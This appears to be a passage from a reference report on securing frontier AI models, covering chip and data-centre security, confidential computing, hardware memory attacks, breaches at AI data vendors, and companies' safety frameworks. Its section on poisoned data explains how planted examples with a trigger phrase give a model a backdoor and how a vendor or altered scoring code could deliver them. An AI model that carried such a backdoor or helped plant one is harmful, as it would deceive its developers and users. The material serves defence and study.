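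Developers are far from that level in any case. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. In December 2026, two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, though Reuters could not verify the report. If both accounts are roughly right, the leading companies moved up about one level in a year and a half, and the two hardest levels remain.

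The task force is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, according to MATS, a research training programme where Thiergart is a mentor. A mock-up can show whether researchers can work under the rules, but testing whether it would stop a state requires an attacker with a state's tools, which only governments have. The quarterly attacks may therefore be the most valuable part of Nevo's plan. They could also start early, since the agencies could try them on the data centres that developers already use.

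## What standards should chip makers and data centres meet?

RAND's SL4 and the SL5 draft both depend on hardware that keeps a model's weights secret while using them. A developer's security can therefore be no better than that of the companies that make its chips and run its data centres.

Hardware firms have to protect their own secrets, such as chip designs, signing keys and firmware (the low-level software that runs on a chip). They also have to supply machines that protect the customer's model, including from the people who run the data centre.

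### What a stolen signing key allows

On 23 February 2022, hackers broke into Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Nvidia said that they took employees' login details and some proprietary information, and had begun to leak it (Arghire, *NVIDIA Confirms Employee Credentials Stolen in Cyberattack*). An extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed to have more than a terabyte of data.

The leak included two code-signing certificates. A software company signs its programs with a secret key, and a certificate lets other computers verify that the key belongs to that company. Anyone else who gets the key can sign programs in the company's name. According to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*, criminals were soon using one of the certificates to pass off malicious programs, including a tool that extracts passwords from a computer's memory, as Nvidia's.

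The two stolen Nvidia certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them in some cases. Microsoft had made an exception in 2015 for drivers with older certificates so that old devices would keep working. It could revoke the stolen certificates, but that might also block genuine Nvidia drivers.

These keys were for Windows software. Neither Arghire nor Tom's Hardware reports a theft of the keys that Nvidia's AI chips use to check their firmware. Such a theft would be far more serious for AI developers. Thiergart and colleagues point out that firmware implements all the chip's other protections, so an attacker who used a stolen key to load altered firmware could turn them off. Chips check firmware against keys built into them at the factory, so unless the maker had built in a spare key, it might have to replace the chips.

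Security experts quoted in ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) stress that companies have to secure the whole process of managing signing certificates. For a chip maker, this should mean keeping each key in a device that can sign files without revealing the key, requiring two people to approve each firmware release, logging every signature, and destroying keys it no longer needs. Nvidia evidently still had at least one usable key about eight years after the key's certificate expired.

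In August 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers from the hacking group Lapsus$ had carried out offences against Nvidia and others, according to Bloomberg Law's *Teenagers Convicted of Uber and Nvidia Lapsus$ UK Hacks* (2023). *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US public-private panel, found that the group broke into well-defended companies without using novel software flaws. Lapsus$ and similar groups tricked employees, bought stolen logins and took over phone numbers to intercept security codes sent by text message. Companies that used security apps or hardware tokens instead of text messages were among the most resilient.

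Those measures belong to RAND's SL2, and a chip maker needs to go much further. A state that wants one developer's weights may find it easier to steal the chip maker's firmware key than to attack the developer directly. A developer at SL4 gains little security from its hardware if the chip maker protects its keys only to SL2. The chip maker should therefore protect its keys at least as well as its most demanding customer protects its weights.

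### Secrets that left TSMC in photographs

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and many others, lost secrets through people it trusted. Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, had joined the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a TSMC equipment supplier. From 2023 to 2025, he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information about the equipment used to make TSMC's 2-nanometre chips. Taipei Times' *Offenders sentenced up to 10 years for spying on TSMC* (2026) reports that the material was photographed and reproduced so that Tokyo Electron could improve its own equipment.

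A limit on file transfers cannot stop someone from photographing a screen. TSMC found irregularities in an internal investigation and reported the case in July 2025, but by then the information had reached its supplier. Investigators later found other TSMC secrets in the subsidiary's cloud storage.

In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and four others to shorter terms, one of them suspended. It also fined the subsidiary NT$150 million (about US$4.8 million), in the first case against a company under Taiwan's National Security Act. Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected appeals by two of the former TSMC employees in July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

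The judge thought that Chen mainly wanted to improve his performance at work, according to WOKV's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years in TSMC*. His motive was therefore commercial, like the former Google engineer's in the United States, but his sentence was about ten times as long. Tokyo Electron said that neither the court nor its own inquiry had found any involvement by the company.

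The stolen information was about making chips and would not help anyone read a customer's model. The more serious danger for a developer is an insider who tampers with chips at the factory. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. Factories therefore need to control what insiders can alter as well as what they can copy.

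### How a protected accelerator works

An accelerator, such as an Nvidia GPU, is a chip specialised for the calculations that AI models need. It sits in a server alongside an ordinary processor, called the host. Without special protection, whoever controls the host's software can read the model's weights from memory. In a rented data centre, that person may be another company's administrator.

Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. Suppose that a developer wants to run its model on rented servers:

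1. At the factory, the chip maker builds a secret identity key into each accelerator. The chip uses this key to sign statements about itself, and outsiders can check the signatures against the maker's certificate.
2. When the server starts, the accelerator checks that its firmware carries the maker's signature. It also records a measurement, a kind of cryptographic fingerprint, of what it has loaded.
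3. The developer's program starts in a protected virtual machine on the host. The host processor encrypts this machine's memory with keys that the data centre's software never receives.
4. The developer's key server sends a random number that it has never used before. The host processor and the accelerator sign reports that include this number and their measurements. This is attestation, and the fresh number stops an attacker from replaying an old report.
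5. The key server checks the signatures and compares the measurements with an approved list. If everything matches, it sends the key that decrypts the weights, in a form that only this virtual machine can open.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerators over an encrypted link. The accelerators also encrypt the data they exchange with one another.

Nvidia's current Blackwell chips can do much of this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that pairs them with an Intel host processor. The system protects the model weights and customers' prompts on the host, in the Blackwell chips and on the links between them. An administrator with full control of the server's ordinary software should see only encrypted data.

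Confidential computing closes the gap that the general standards leave while a model is running. This may be why the experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked it fourth in importance among ways to improve AI security.

### What today's chips leave unprotected

Blackwell's protection depends on the host processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that the protected virtual machine holds the sensitive code and data before they reach the accelerator, and has full power to configure the accelerator. A flaw in Intel's or AMD's protection could therefore expose a model even if Nvidia's chip worked perfectly. The paper cites eight studies that found such flaws in AMD's technology and four that found them in Intel's.

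In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the accelerator blocks the host's access to its memory before decrypting anything, and encrypts the results before restoring access. An attacker with complete control of the host could then stop the work but not read the data. They cite a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC that works without trusting the host processor, but they don't know whether chips that meet their requirements will be available in time.

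*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, points out that attestation shows which code a machine has loaded, but not whether that code is correct. If the developer's approved program has a flaw that lets customers extract the weights, the chip will still run it and produce a valid attestation report.

Thiergart and colleagues also worry about composition attacks, in which an attacker combines permitted operations to achieve a forbidden result. For example, a chip might allow one operation that copies a block of numbers and another that sends results to the host. Each is harmless in normal use, but an attacker who controls their order could copy the weights into the results. Current products have no mechanism to prevent this.

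They suggest two remedies. Firmware could check that operations run only in an approved order, which would need the chip maker's cooperation. Or the developer could merge many small operations into a few larger ones and verify that these don't leak data, alone or in combination. This wouldn't need the chip maker's cooperation, but it would complicate the developer's software and give researchers who change their code every day more to verify.

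### Attacks that start by opening the machine

Manufacturers' threat models generally exclude attackers who can tamper with the hardware, and those of research systems often do too. *PAL*M* (2026), for example, which attests to properties of large generative models, leaves out attacks in which someone taps the memory connections or swaps one GPU for another.

In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks of this kind, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both use an interposer, a small device that the attacker inserts between a memory module and its slot. TEE.fail records the encrypted traffic and looks for patterns that reveal secrets. Battering RAM maps several memory addresses to the same physical location and exploits the overlap to extract secrets.

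Both attacks exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted version is the same both times. The attacker can't read the data directly but can tell when it repeats, and with enough repetitions can work out some of it. According to *TEE Anchor*, fixing this requires a change to the processor's encryption hardware, so owners of existing machines can't fix the problem with an update.

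The attacks target the host's memory, but they could still affect the accelerator, because the host runs the virtual machine that configures it. An attacker who extracted the host's secrets might never need to attack Nvidia's chip.

*AMD SEV-SNP* argues that such attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out of the threat model. This is a reasonable description of what the product does, but the company that runs a cloud data centre usually controls both the server's software and the building. AMD's threat model treats that company's software as untrusted, yet relies on the company to protect the hardware. The product therefore gives a developer useful protection against a hacker in the cloud company's network, but much less against the company itself or a government that can order the company to cooperate.

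Tamper-resistant hardware could narrow this gap. Thiergart and colleagues call for accelerators that detect tampering and perhaps erase their secrets when they do. Experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked a tamper-proof module for model weights eighth in importance. Until such products exist, data centres have to rely on the physical security of the building to protect the chips.

### Locking weights to approved hardware

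Developers face this problem most directly when a customer wants to run a model on its own machines. Some governments and companies insist on this, often to keep their data within national borders. Once the weights leave the developer's servers, the developer has no technical way to enforce its contract with the customer.

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard meant to provide one. Pogorelec (2026) describes how it works in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. The developer signs a list of conditions that the customer's hardware and software must meet. The weights stay encrypted until a key broker, a service that controls the decryption key, has checked the machine's attestation against those conditions, much as in steps 4 and 5 above. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions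 change.

OPAQUE says it has run this exchange with an Nvidia H100, the generation before Blackwell, and on separate AMD and Intel servers. Outsiders can't confirm that from the public demonstration, which runs the broker and the workload as one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on the GPU. A developer that passes them knows the protocol's logic works, but still has to test the machine it plans to use.

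Even after a successful test on real chips, the broker would still be unable to distinguish an authorised machine from an attacker who has extracted that machine's secret key, because both produce valid signatures. Withdrawing access doesn't help once the attacker has decrypted and copied the weights.

OPAQUE says that the standard "protects the model from the customer", but a customer who runs the model in its own building could open a server and insert an interposer. The standard would protect fairly well against a customer who might break the contract by changing software, but poorly against one with a hardware laboratory. OPAQUE acknowledges the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

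### What this means for the data centre

*TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded sites resist these attacks better because someone has to install the interposer by hand. A data-centre standard should therefore cover everyone who can open a server, including repair staff and contractors. Two people should be present whenever a server that holds weights is open, and an inspector should check the memory slots before the server returns to service. The SL5 draft already requires two authorised people in its secure rooms, but a developer could ask for this rule in an ordinary data centre much sooner.

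Administrators use a server's remote-management controller, a small separate computer, to restart or repair the server from elsewhere. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* lists this controller among the ways an attacker can reach the GPU's configuration. Physical guards don't protect it, so it should have its own isolated network and strong login protection.

Attestation could also help to enforce the site rules. An ordinary attestation report identifies a chip but doesn't show whether it is in a guarded building. A developer could keep a list of the chips that its inspectors have seen installed, and refuse to send keys to any others. The data centre would have to report any chip that left for repair, and the developer would remove it from the list. This would stop a thief from obtaining keys with a genuine chip that had never been in the building, but it wouldn't stop a thief from tampering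 with a listed one.

### Checking the hardware before it arrives

These rules don't help if the chip was counterfeit or altered before delivery. Thiergart and colleagues refer developers to SP 800-161, NIST's guidance on supply-chain cybersecurity risks, for most of these risks, and cite it in ten controls in their original draft. Their main checks catch different problems, and the limits in the last column follow from how each check works.

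| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of suppliers, ranked by how critical they are | A vital part from a company that nobody has assessed | Weak security at a company that passed its assessment |
| Lists of approved bidders and manufacturers | Counterfeits from unknown traders | Tampering at an approved factory |
| X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests | Counterfeit, added or swapped parts | A small change inside a complex chip |
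| Tests of security features on a sample of accelerators | A feature that doesn't work as the maker described | A few altered chips in a large delivery |
| Flow-down terms in contracts | Subcontractors with no security duties | Subcontractors that ignore their duties |

The sample tests check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Testing a single chip may be enough to reveal a fault in the maker's design, because every chip will have it.

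Samples are much less useful against targeted tampering. If an attacker alters 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000, a developer that examines 100 at random has only about a 10% chance of picking any of the altered ones, and the examination might not reveal the change. For a 90% chance, it would have to examine about 2,000. It would do better to prevent tampering by sealing and tracking shipments and not telling suppliers which chips will hold the most valuable model.

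SP 800-161 also recommends using several suppliers, so that one compromised company can't affect everything. This is good advice for cables and network equipment but hard to follow for advanced accelerators, which few companies can make. Thiergart and colleagues accept other safeguards where the market offers too little choice. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme, which vets chip suppliers, could help with some components, but private companies can use it only when working on a government contract.

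A developer has the most influence over a chip's security before the chip exists. The maker has to include security features before it sends the final design to the factory, so Thiergart and colleagues want developers to state their requirements while the maker is still planning the chip, and to write them into the purchase contract. A large customer could do this, but a small developer that rents a few servers has little chance of changing a chip maker's plans and will depend on the security features that larger buyers have already negotiated or a common standard already requires.

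## What standards should the firms that handle AI training data meet?

Unlike a chip maker, a data vendor can't do its job without learning a lot about the model its customer plans to train. Before the vendor's workers can write or grade examples, they need to know what the developer wants the model to do, and often how the developer will score it. Developers often share this information with vendors much smaller than themselves.

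### Who the firms are and what they hold

Labelling companies such as Scale AI recruit many people to mark up images, rank a model's answers and write examples. Newer marketplaces recruit specialists. Mercor, for example, finds experts in medicine, law and literature for customers that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Other firms make training environments, which are simulated workplaces or software where a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. Developers also send data to companies that measure website traffic, answer support requests, store files or host models.

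| Kind of firm | What it may hold | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling company | Task instructions, sample answers, users' conversations | The developer's aims and methods; a chance to alter labels |
| Expert marketplace | The same, plus contractors' CVs, identity papers and recorded interviews | Material for identity theft as well |
| Maker of training environments | Tasks, correct answers and scoring code | A preview of the next model's skills; a chance to reward the wrong behaviour |
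| Analytics or support vendor | Names, email addresses, usage records and support tickets | Material for convincing phishing emails |
| Storage or model-hosting company | Datasets, logs, unfinished models and access keys | The data itself, and a way into the customer's systems |

Task instructions can reveal more than they appear to. A manual for people who grade medical answers might list the current model's mistakes, the points deducted for each and several examples of an ideal reply.

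One intrusion at a vendor that serves several AI developers can expose them all, however good their own security is. Testing firms pose the same risk. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) connects the summer's three incidents with AI agents to one supplier. Only two of the three came from configuration errors, so they did not all have the same cause.

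Splitting the work among more vendors reduces how much data each can lose but gives attackers more targets. If each vendor had an independent 5% chance of a breach in a year (an invented figure), a developer with ten vendors would have about a 40% chance of at least one breach that year.

### The breaches so far

| Vendor | Date | Cause | Data exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Reported in 2025 | Documents open to anyone with the link | Instructions, training data and project files for Google, Meta and xAI |
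| Mixpanel | November 2025 | Phishing by text message | Names, email addresses, rough locations and account numbers of some OpenAI users |
| Mercor | March 2026 | Malicious code in an outside software library | Contractors' personal data; possibly customers' datasets and project details |
| Fireworks AI | October 2026 | Misuse of internal credentials, then a break-in through a cloud provider | Billing records, access keys, datasets and incomplete models |

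Scale AI ran projects for major customers in public Google Docs, so reporters from Business Insider could read thousands of pages in 85 of them without breaking in. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through ‘Incredibly Janky’ Document* reports that the files included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. Some files were also editable, so a stranger might have been able to change the work.

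Mixpanel measured how people used OpenAI's website for software developers. Hackers got into some of Mixpanel's systems with a phishing text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025). OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says that the attacker took no chats, passwords or payment details. Mixpanel learned of the intrusion on 8 or 9 November (accounts differ) and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began wider reviews of its vendors and promised stricter requirements for all of them, but did not specify the requirements. OpenAI could also have sent Mixpanel less data, since a firm can count visits without knowing the visitors' names.

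The Mercor breach began with LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. A group called TeamPCP planted code in it to collect login details. The code was removed within hours of its discovery, but programmers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, and Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Hackers using the name Lapsus$, which the group that broke into Nvidia in 2022 also used, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor.

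Mercor has confirmed the breach but not that figure. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by a law firm that acts for claimants, gives a breakdown from a court complaint: 211 gigabytes of candidates' records, about three terabytes of interview videos and identity checks, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data. Another suit alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web (2026). These are allegations, and the complaints give different dates for the attack.

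Mercor's customers had no common rule on when to suspend a breached vendor, so each had to decide for itself. Meta paused its work with the company, as its spokesman confirmed in a Wall Street Journal report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. According to Benzinga, OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether the attackers had obtained its training data, and said the breach had not affected its users' data.

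The stolen information may also have helped outsiders reach one of Anthropic's most restricted models. Fortune (2026) reported that members of an online forum gained access in April to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group reportedly found the model by combining that person's login with details from the Mercor breach. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor's systems. The account comes from an anonymous source, who supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration. If the account is accurate, information about where a model runs also needs protection.

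The Fireworks case shows how much access an attacker can gain from a single key. Fireworks hosts and trains models for other companies, including Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area that held records of users' coding sessions. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* notes that these users had not turned on the editor's privacy mode, so Cursor could use their sessions for training.

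An attacker who got the key from Fireworks copied the records and found working login details in some of them. The attacker used those logins to enter other Cursor systems and obtain a credential for publishing software. On 29 October the attacker used that credential to replace Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace with a version that tried to install a backdoor. Up to 5,000 users received it during the 11 hours it was available, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. Removing the passwords from the training records would have prevented the attacker from entering the other Cursor systems this way.

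Uber and Notion, a workplace-software company, also lost data through Fireworks. Inc. Russia reports that Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers. It also lists model weights among the stolen material, though not a frontier developer's. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks notified Notion on 2 November, nine days after the second intrusion. Notion cut its connection to Fireworks and deleted its data there. According to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*, Fireworks first said it had found no evidence that the attackers reached customers' datasets or models, but later corrected this. Customers should therefore treat a vendor's first notice as provisional.

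### Poisoned data

An attacker who can write to a dataset may do more damage than one who can only read it. In the simplest kind of data poisoning, the attacker adds examples in which an unusual phrase comes before a particular behaviour. A model trained on enough of these examples learns the connection, which gives it a backdoor. The model behaves normally in tests, because the testers don't know the phrase, but misbehaves when someone uses it.

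In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to install a backdoor in models of every size they tried. The larger models trained on more text, so the planted documents made up a much smaller share of their training data. An attacker may therefore need a roughly fixed number of documents rather than a fixed percentage of the data.

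The result is limited because the models were much smaller than today's frontier models and the backdoor only made them produce gibberish. It might take many more examples to teach a model something subtle, such as writing insecure code for one customer, and later training might remove the behaviour. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set, which is hard to guarantee with text on the public web because developers filter it heavily.

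An attacker can get planted data into training more reliably through a data vendor, because the developer has paid for the vendor's files and intends to use them. One contractor writing 20 examples a day could produce 250 in less than three weeks. An attacker who altered the scoring code in a training environment would need to change even less. If the code gave full marks to a program that skips a security check, the model could learn to skip the check without seeing any planted documents.

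### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the most detailed legal duties for outside firms that handle data. It distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A developer that sends users' conversations to a labelling company would normally be the controller, and the labelling company would be the processor.

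Article 28 allows a controller to use only processors that give sufficient guarantees of protection. The two firms must have a binding contract, under which the processor:

- acts only on the controller's documented instructions and binds its staff to confidentiality;
- gets written authorisation before it brings in another processor, passes the same data-protection duties on to that firm, and remains liable to the controller if the firm fails;
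- deletes or returns the data when the work ends;
- provides the information needed to show that it complies, and allows audits.

Article 32 requires both firms to have security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the cost and the state of the art. It mentions encryption, replacing names with codes, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing. Like most of the general standards, it sets no minimum strength for these measures.

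These duties apply only to personal data, so the GDPR does not cover an instruction manual that names nobody, however much it reveals about a developer's methods. The contract duties may also not cover a marketplace's files on its own contractors, because the marketplace collects identity documents for its own purposes and is probably the controller of those files. Article 32 still applies to the marketplace, but the developer would have no right under Article 28 to inspect how it stores them.

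### Questionnaires, contracts and records

For everything else, developers rely mainly on questionnaires and contracts. In a security questionnaire, a vendor states whether it encrypts data, how it checks its staff and when it last tested its defences. The vendor is describing its own security, so customers often ask for a SOC 2 report as well.

The reliability of those reports depends on the people who produce them. Inc. describes an anonymous exposé accusing Delve, which helps companies get certified, of fabricating evidence and producing identical audit reports. Delve disputes this and says the similarities come from standard templates. Several of its customers have said they are moving to rivals. A developer can protect itself by checking who signed a vendor's report and testing a few of the controls directly.

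Even an honest report would not have revealed the Mercor attack in advance, because such reports describe a past period and the malicious code was new. A more useful question is how quickly the vendor could find every machine that runs a given library and replace every password on those machines. A vendor could also wait a few days before installing routine updates, which would probably have kept out the altered LiteLLM. Urgent security fixes would need an exception.

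Flow-down terms can cover the vendor's own suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues also want developers to look into fourth- and fifth-party suppliers, meaning their suppliers' suppliers and the firms that supply those. The second Fireworks intrusion supports this, since it started at a cloud company that Fireworks' customers had probably never assessed. But a contract binds only the parties that sign it, and the volunteers who maintain free software haven't signed one, so the vendor has to take responsibility for the code it installs.

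A contract also protects a developer much less once the vendor has gone out of business. Sama, a labelling company that once worked for Meta and OpenAI, is winding down and selling its assets (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). A developer should not wait until the end of a contract to have its data returned or deleted, because the vendor may no longer have staff to do it. The developer could require deletion after each batch, or keep the decryption keys itself so that it can make the remaining files unreadable.

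Records of origin help a developer trace bad data. For each item, the vendor would record who wrote it and when, which version of the instructions applied, and who changed it later. It would also store a cryptographic fingerprint, which would reveal any later alteration. If the developer caught a contractor planting bad data, it could find everything that person had written and see which models had trained on it.

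These records can't show that an item was made in good faith. A careful saboteur will keep the records in order, and someone using a stolen account will leave the account holder's name on the file. For text from the web, the developer may know only the address and the date of collection. But the records could help to settle disputes about ownership. Contractors suing Mercor allege that it trained customers' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor calls the claim speculative.

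### Screening what comes in

Under the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, outside data first enters a staging area that is physically separate from the developer's internal systems. Automated tools check everything a model might read, including images, audio, code and configuration files. They look for poisoning, attempts to override a model's safeguards, and inputs designed to make it err. Data that passes can move into the internal systems. Anything the tools flag or can't process is quarantined, and people review all of it or a sample.

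Thiergart and colleagues call the detection of such content "an open research problem" and list its feasibility among their main uncertainties. The detector also has to work while an attacker tries to fool it. Thiergart and colleagues' detailed controls require human review only for data that the tools have quarantined, so a poisoned file that passes the automated check may reach the model without anyone seeing it.

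People can't simply read everything a detector quarantines, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a developer receives ten million documents, 250 of them poisoned. A detector that catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly quarantines 1% of the harmless ones would miss 25 poisoned documents and quarantine about 100,000 harmless ones. Reading those harmless documents at two minutes each would take over 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of one person's work. An attacker who knew the detector's success rate could plant 2,500 documents and still get 250 through.

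Screening is still worthwhile because it stops careless attackers and makes skilled ones plant more material, which reviewers are more likely to notice. Vendors' data is more practical to screen than web text because there is less of it and each item has a known author. A developer can compare each contractor's work with other contractors' work on the same task, and mix in questions whose answers it already knows. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the files that passed, so that the developer can estimate how much the detector misses.

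### Requirements graded by what the vendor holds

No published standard combines these measures for data vendors. The table below is this reference's own synthesis, based on the breaches and rules above. Each grade includes the requirements of the grades before it.

| What the vendor holds | Requirements | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| **Grade 1:** public material only | A separate account for each worker, with phishing-resistant login; a list of all outside software; origin records for each item | Self-assessment, with spot checks by the developer |
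| **Grade 2:** personal data about users or workers | Collection of only what the task needs; encryption; removal of passwords and names from logs; fixed deletion dates; notice of a suspected breach within 24 hours | A contract modelled on Article 28; a SOC 2 Type 2 report covering the systems in use |
| **Grade 3:** unreleased instructions, tasks or scoring code | No public links; a separate workspace for each developer; two people to approve changes to instructions and scoring code; flow-down to every subcontractor | An attack on the workspace by outside testers |
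| **Grade 4:** unreleased models or keys to the developer's systems | The same security level as the developer; keys that expire quickly and open only what one task needs | Inspection by the developer, which can cut off access at once |

These grades mainly reflect what an attacker could steal. The risk of poisoning depends more on what the developer does with the vendor's work. A firm that labels public photographs holds no secrets, but its labels might train a model that guides vehicles. The developer should therefore screen all training data, whatever the vendor's grade.

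The requirements would have prevented some of the breaches more reliably than others. A ban on public links would have stopped the Scale AI leak. A short-lived key would have given the Fireworks attacker less time to copy Cursor's records. The Mercor attack would have been harder to prevent, but separate workspaces and deletion dates would have left less data to steal.

A small vendor could probably meet the first two grades with ordinary cloud services and some discipline. Grade 3 is much harder for a firm of ten people, which can't easily run separate systems for each customer or pay for regular penetration tests. The developer could instead provide a workspace that the vendor's staff use through a browser, without keeping any files. Few small vendors could meet Grade 4, so developers should avoid giving them anything that requires it.

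The same arrangement would suit individual contractors. A doctor who writes sample answers at home can use a hardware security key and a browser, but can't run a security programme. The doctor could still photograph the screen, as happened at TSMC. The developer can limit the loss by showing each contractor only part of a project, though people who don't know what their work is for may do it worse.

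Monitoring contractors more closely also carries risks. Claimants suing Mercor object to its monitoring of workers' computers and say that the stolen data included facial biometrics and screenshots from those computers, according to teiss. Monitoring inside the developer's workspace would capture less of a worker's private life than monitoring software on a personal laptop.

If developers impose strict requirements without helping to pay for them, small vendors may leave the market. A few large firms would then each serve more developers, so a breach at any one of them would expose more companies at once.

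## What have AI companies committed to, and do they keep to it?

Developers can dictate security terms to their vendors, and they mostly set their own terms too. Many publish these in a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties a model's safeguards to its abilities. The company promises stronger safeguards, including protection against theft of the model, if tests show that the model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon.

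At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies pledged to publish frontier safety frameworks. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, graded twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

### What the companies promised

The table gives the security terms as SaferAI's researchers described them. Companies may have changed their terms since, as Anthropic has.

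| Company | What triggers stronger security | What the company promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ability to help novices make weapons of mass destruction, or to automate AI research | Its own ASL-3 security standard, then ASL-4 |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" capability | Detailed measures and independent security audits at High; few details at Critical, where it would halt development |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels" | RAND security levels, with reasons |
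| Meta | Ability to "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios | Access for only a few experts at the highest level; a stop to development if safeguards fail |
| xAI | No specific capability thresholds, though its draft had some | "Appropriate information security standards", without details |
| MiniMax, Zhipu AI (China) | No framework, despite the Seoul pledge | – |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek (China) | No framework and no pledge | – |

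Google DeepMind cites RAND's security levels, so outsiders can look up which attackers it means to stop. xAI's wording could describe almost any protection. Meta's trigger for stronger security depends partly on other companies. If a rival's model already makes the same harm possible, Meta's model would not "uniquely enable" it and might not need the stronger security.

The lack of frameworks from Chinese companies matters less where a company publishes its models' weights, as Thiergart suggested Chinese developers were doing with most of their models. But those companies still hold customers' data and unreleased models, and have made no comparable public promise to protect them.

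### Whom Anthropic meant to keep out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) named the attackers that ASL-3 security should stop, including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programmes that attack many targets with known techniques. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

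It also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, which Anthropic defined as anyone, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. ASL-3 would therefore not require protection against the storage administrator who copies a model while restoring backups. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop her, so a company could meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3, despite the similar names.

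Anthropic added this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it first put ASL-3 into effect. It reasoned that a biological weapons disaster would probably require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get it by getting around a model's safeguards than through theft. But an insider who posted the weights online would make an unguarded copy available to everyone.

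Anthropic's actual defences may have gone further than its standard required. In October 2024, it published a non-binding list of planned controls that included ending permanent high-level access to the model weights, requiring several people to approve access, and planting fake weights as decoys. All of these would make theft harder for the insiders it later excluded from the standard.

Anthropic narrowed another promise that same month, when it removed protection against distillation, a kind of copying, from ASL-2, its lower standard. It said that models at that level could not yet do serious harm. That may have been true of catastrophic harm, but the policy no longer covered distillation, which Anthropic later said rivals were doing on an industrial scale.

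### From requirement to recommendation

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The table compares the last version before the rewrite with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model that could help novices make biological weapons | ASL-3 security required | Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections |
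| Model that could dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 security required, to stop theft by states | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" recommended for the whole industry; Anthropic promises security research and closer monitoring |
| Security not ready in time | Interim measures, or deletion of the weights; no training of equally capable models | A duty to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
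| Insiders with access to the weights | Outside ASL-3 | The industry recommendation covers everyone up to the chief executive |
| Public reporting | Summaries when Anthropic releases a model | A report on risks every three to six months, and dated goals |

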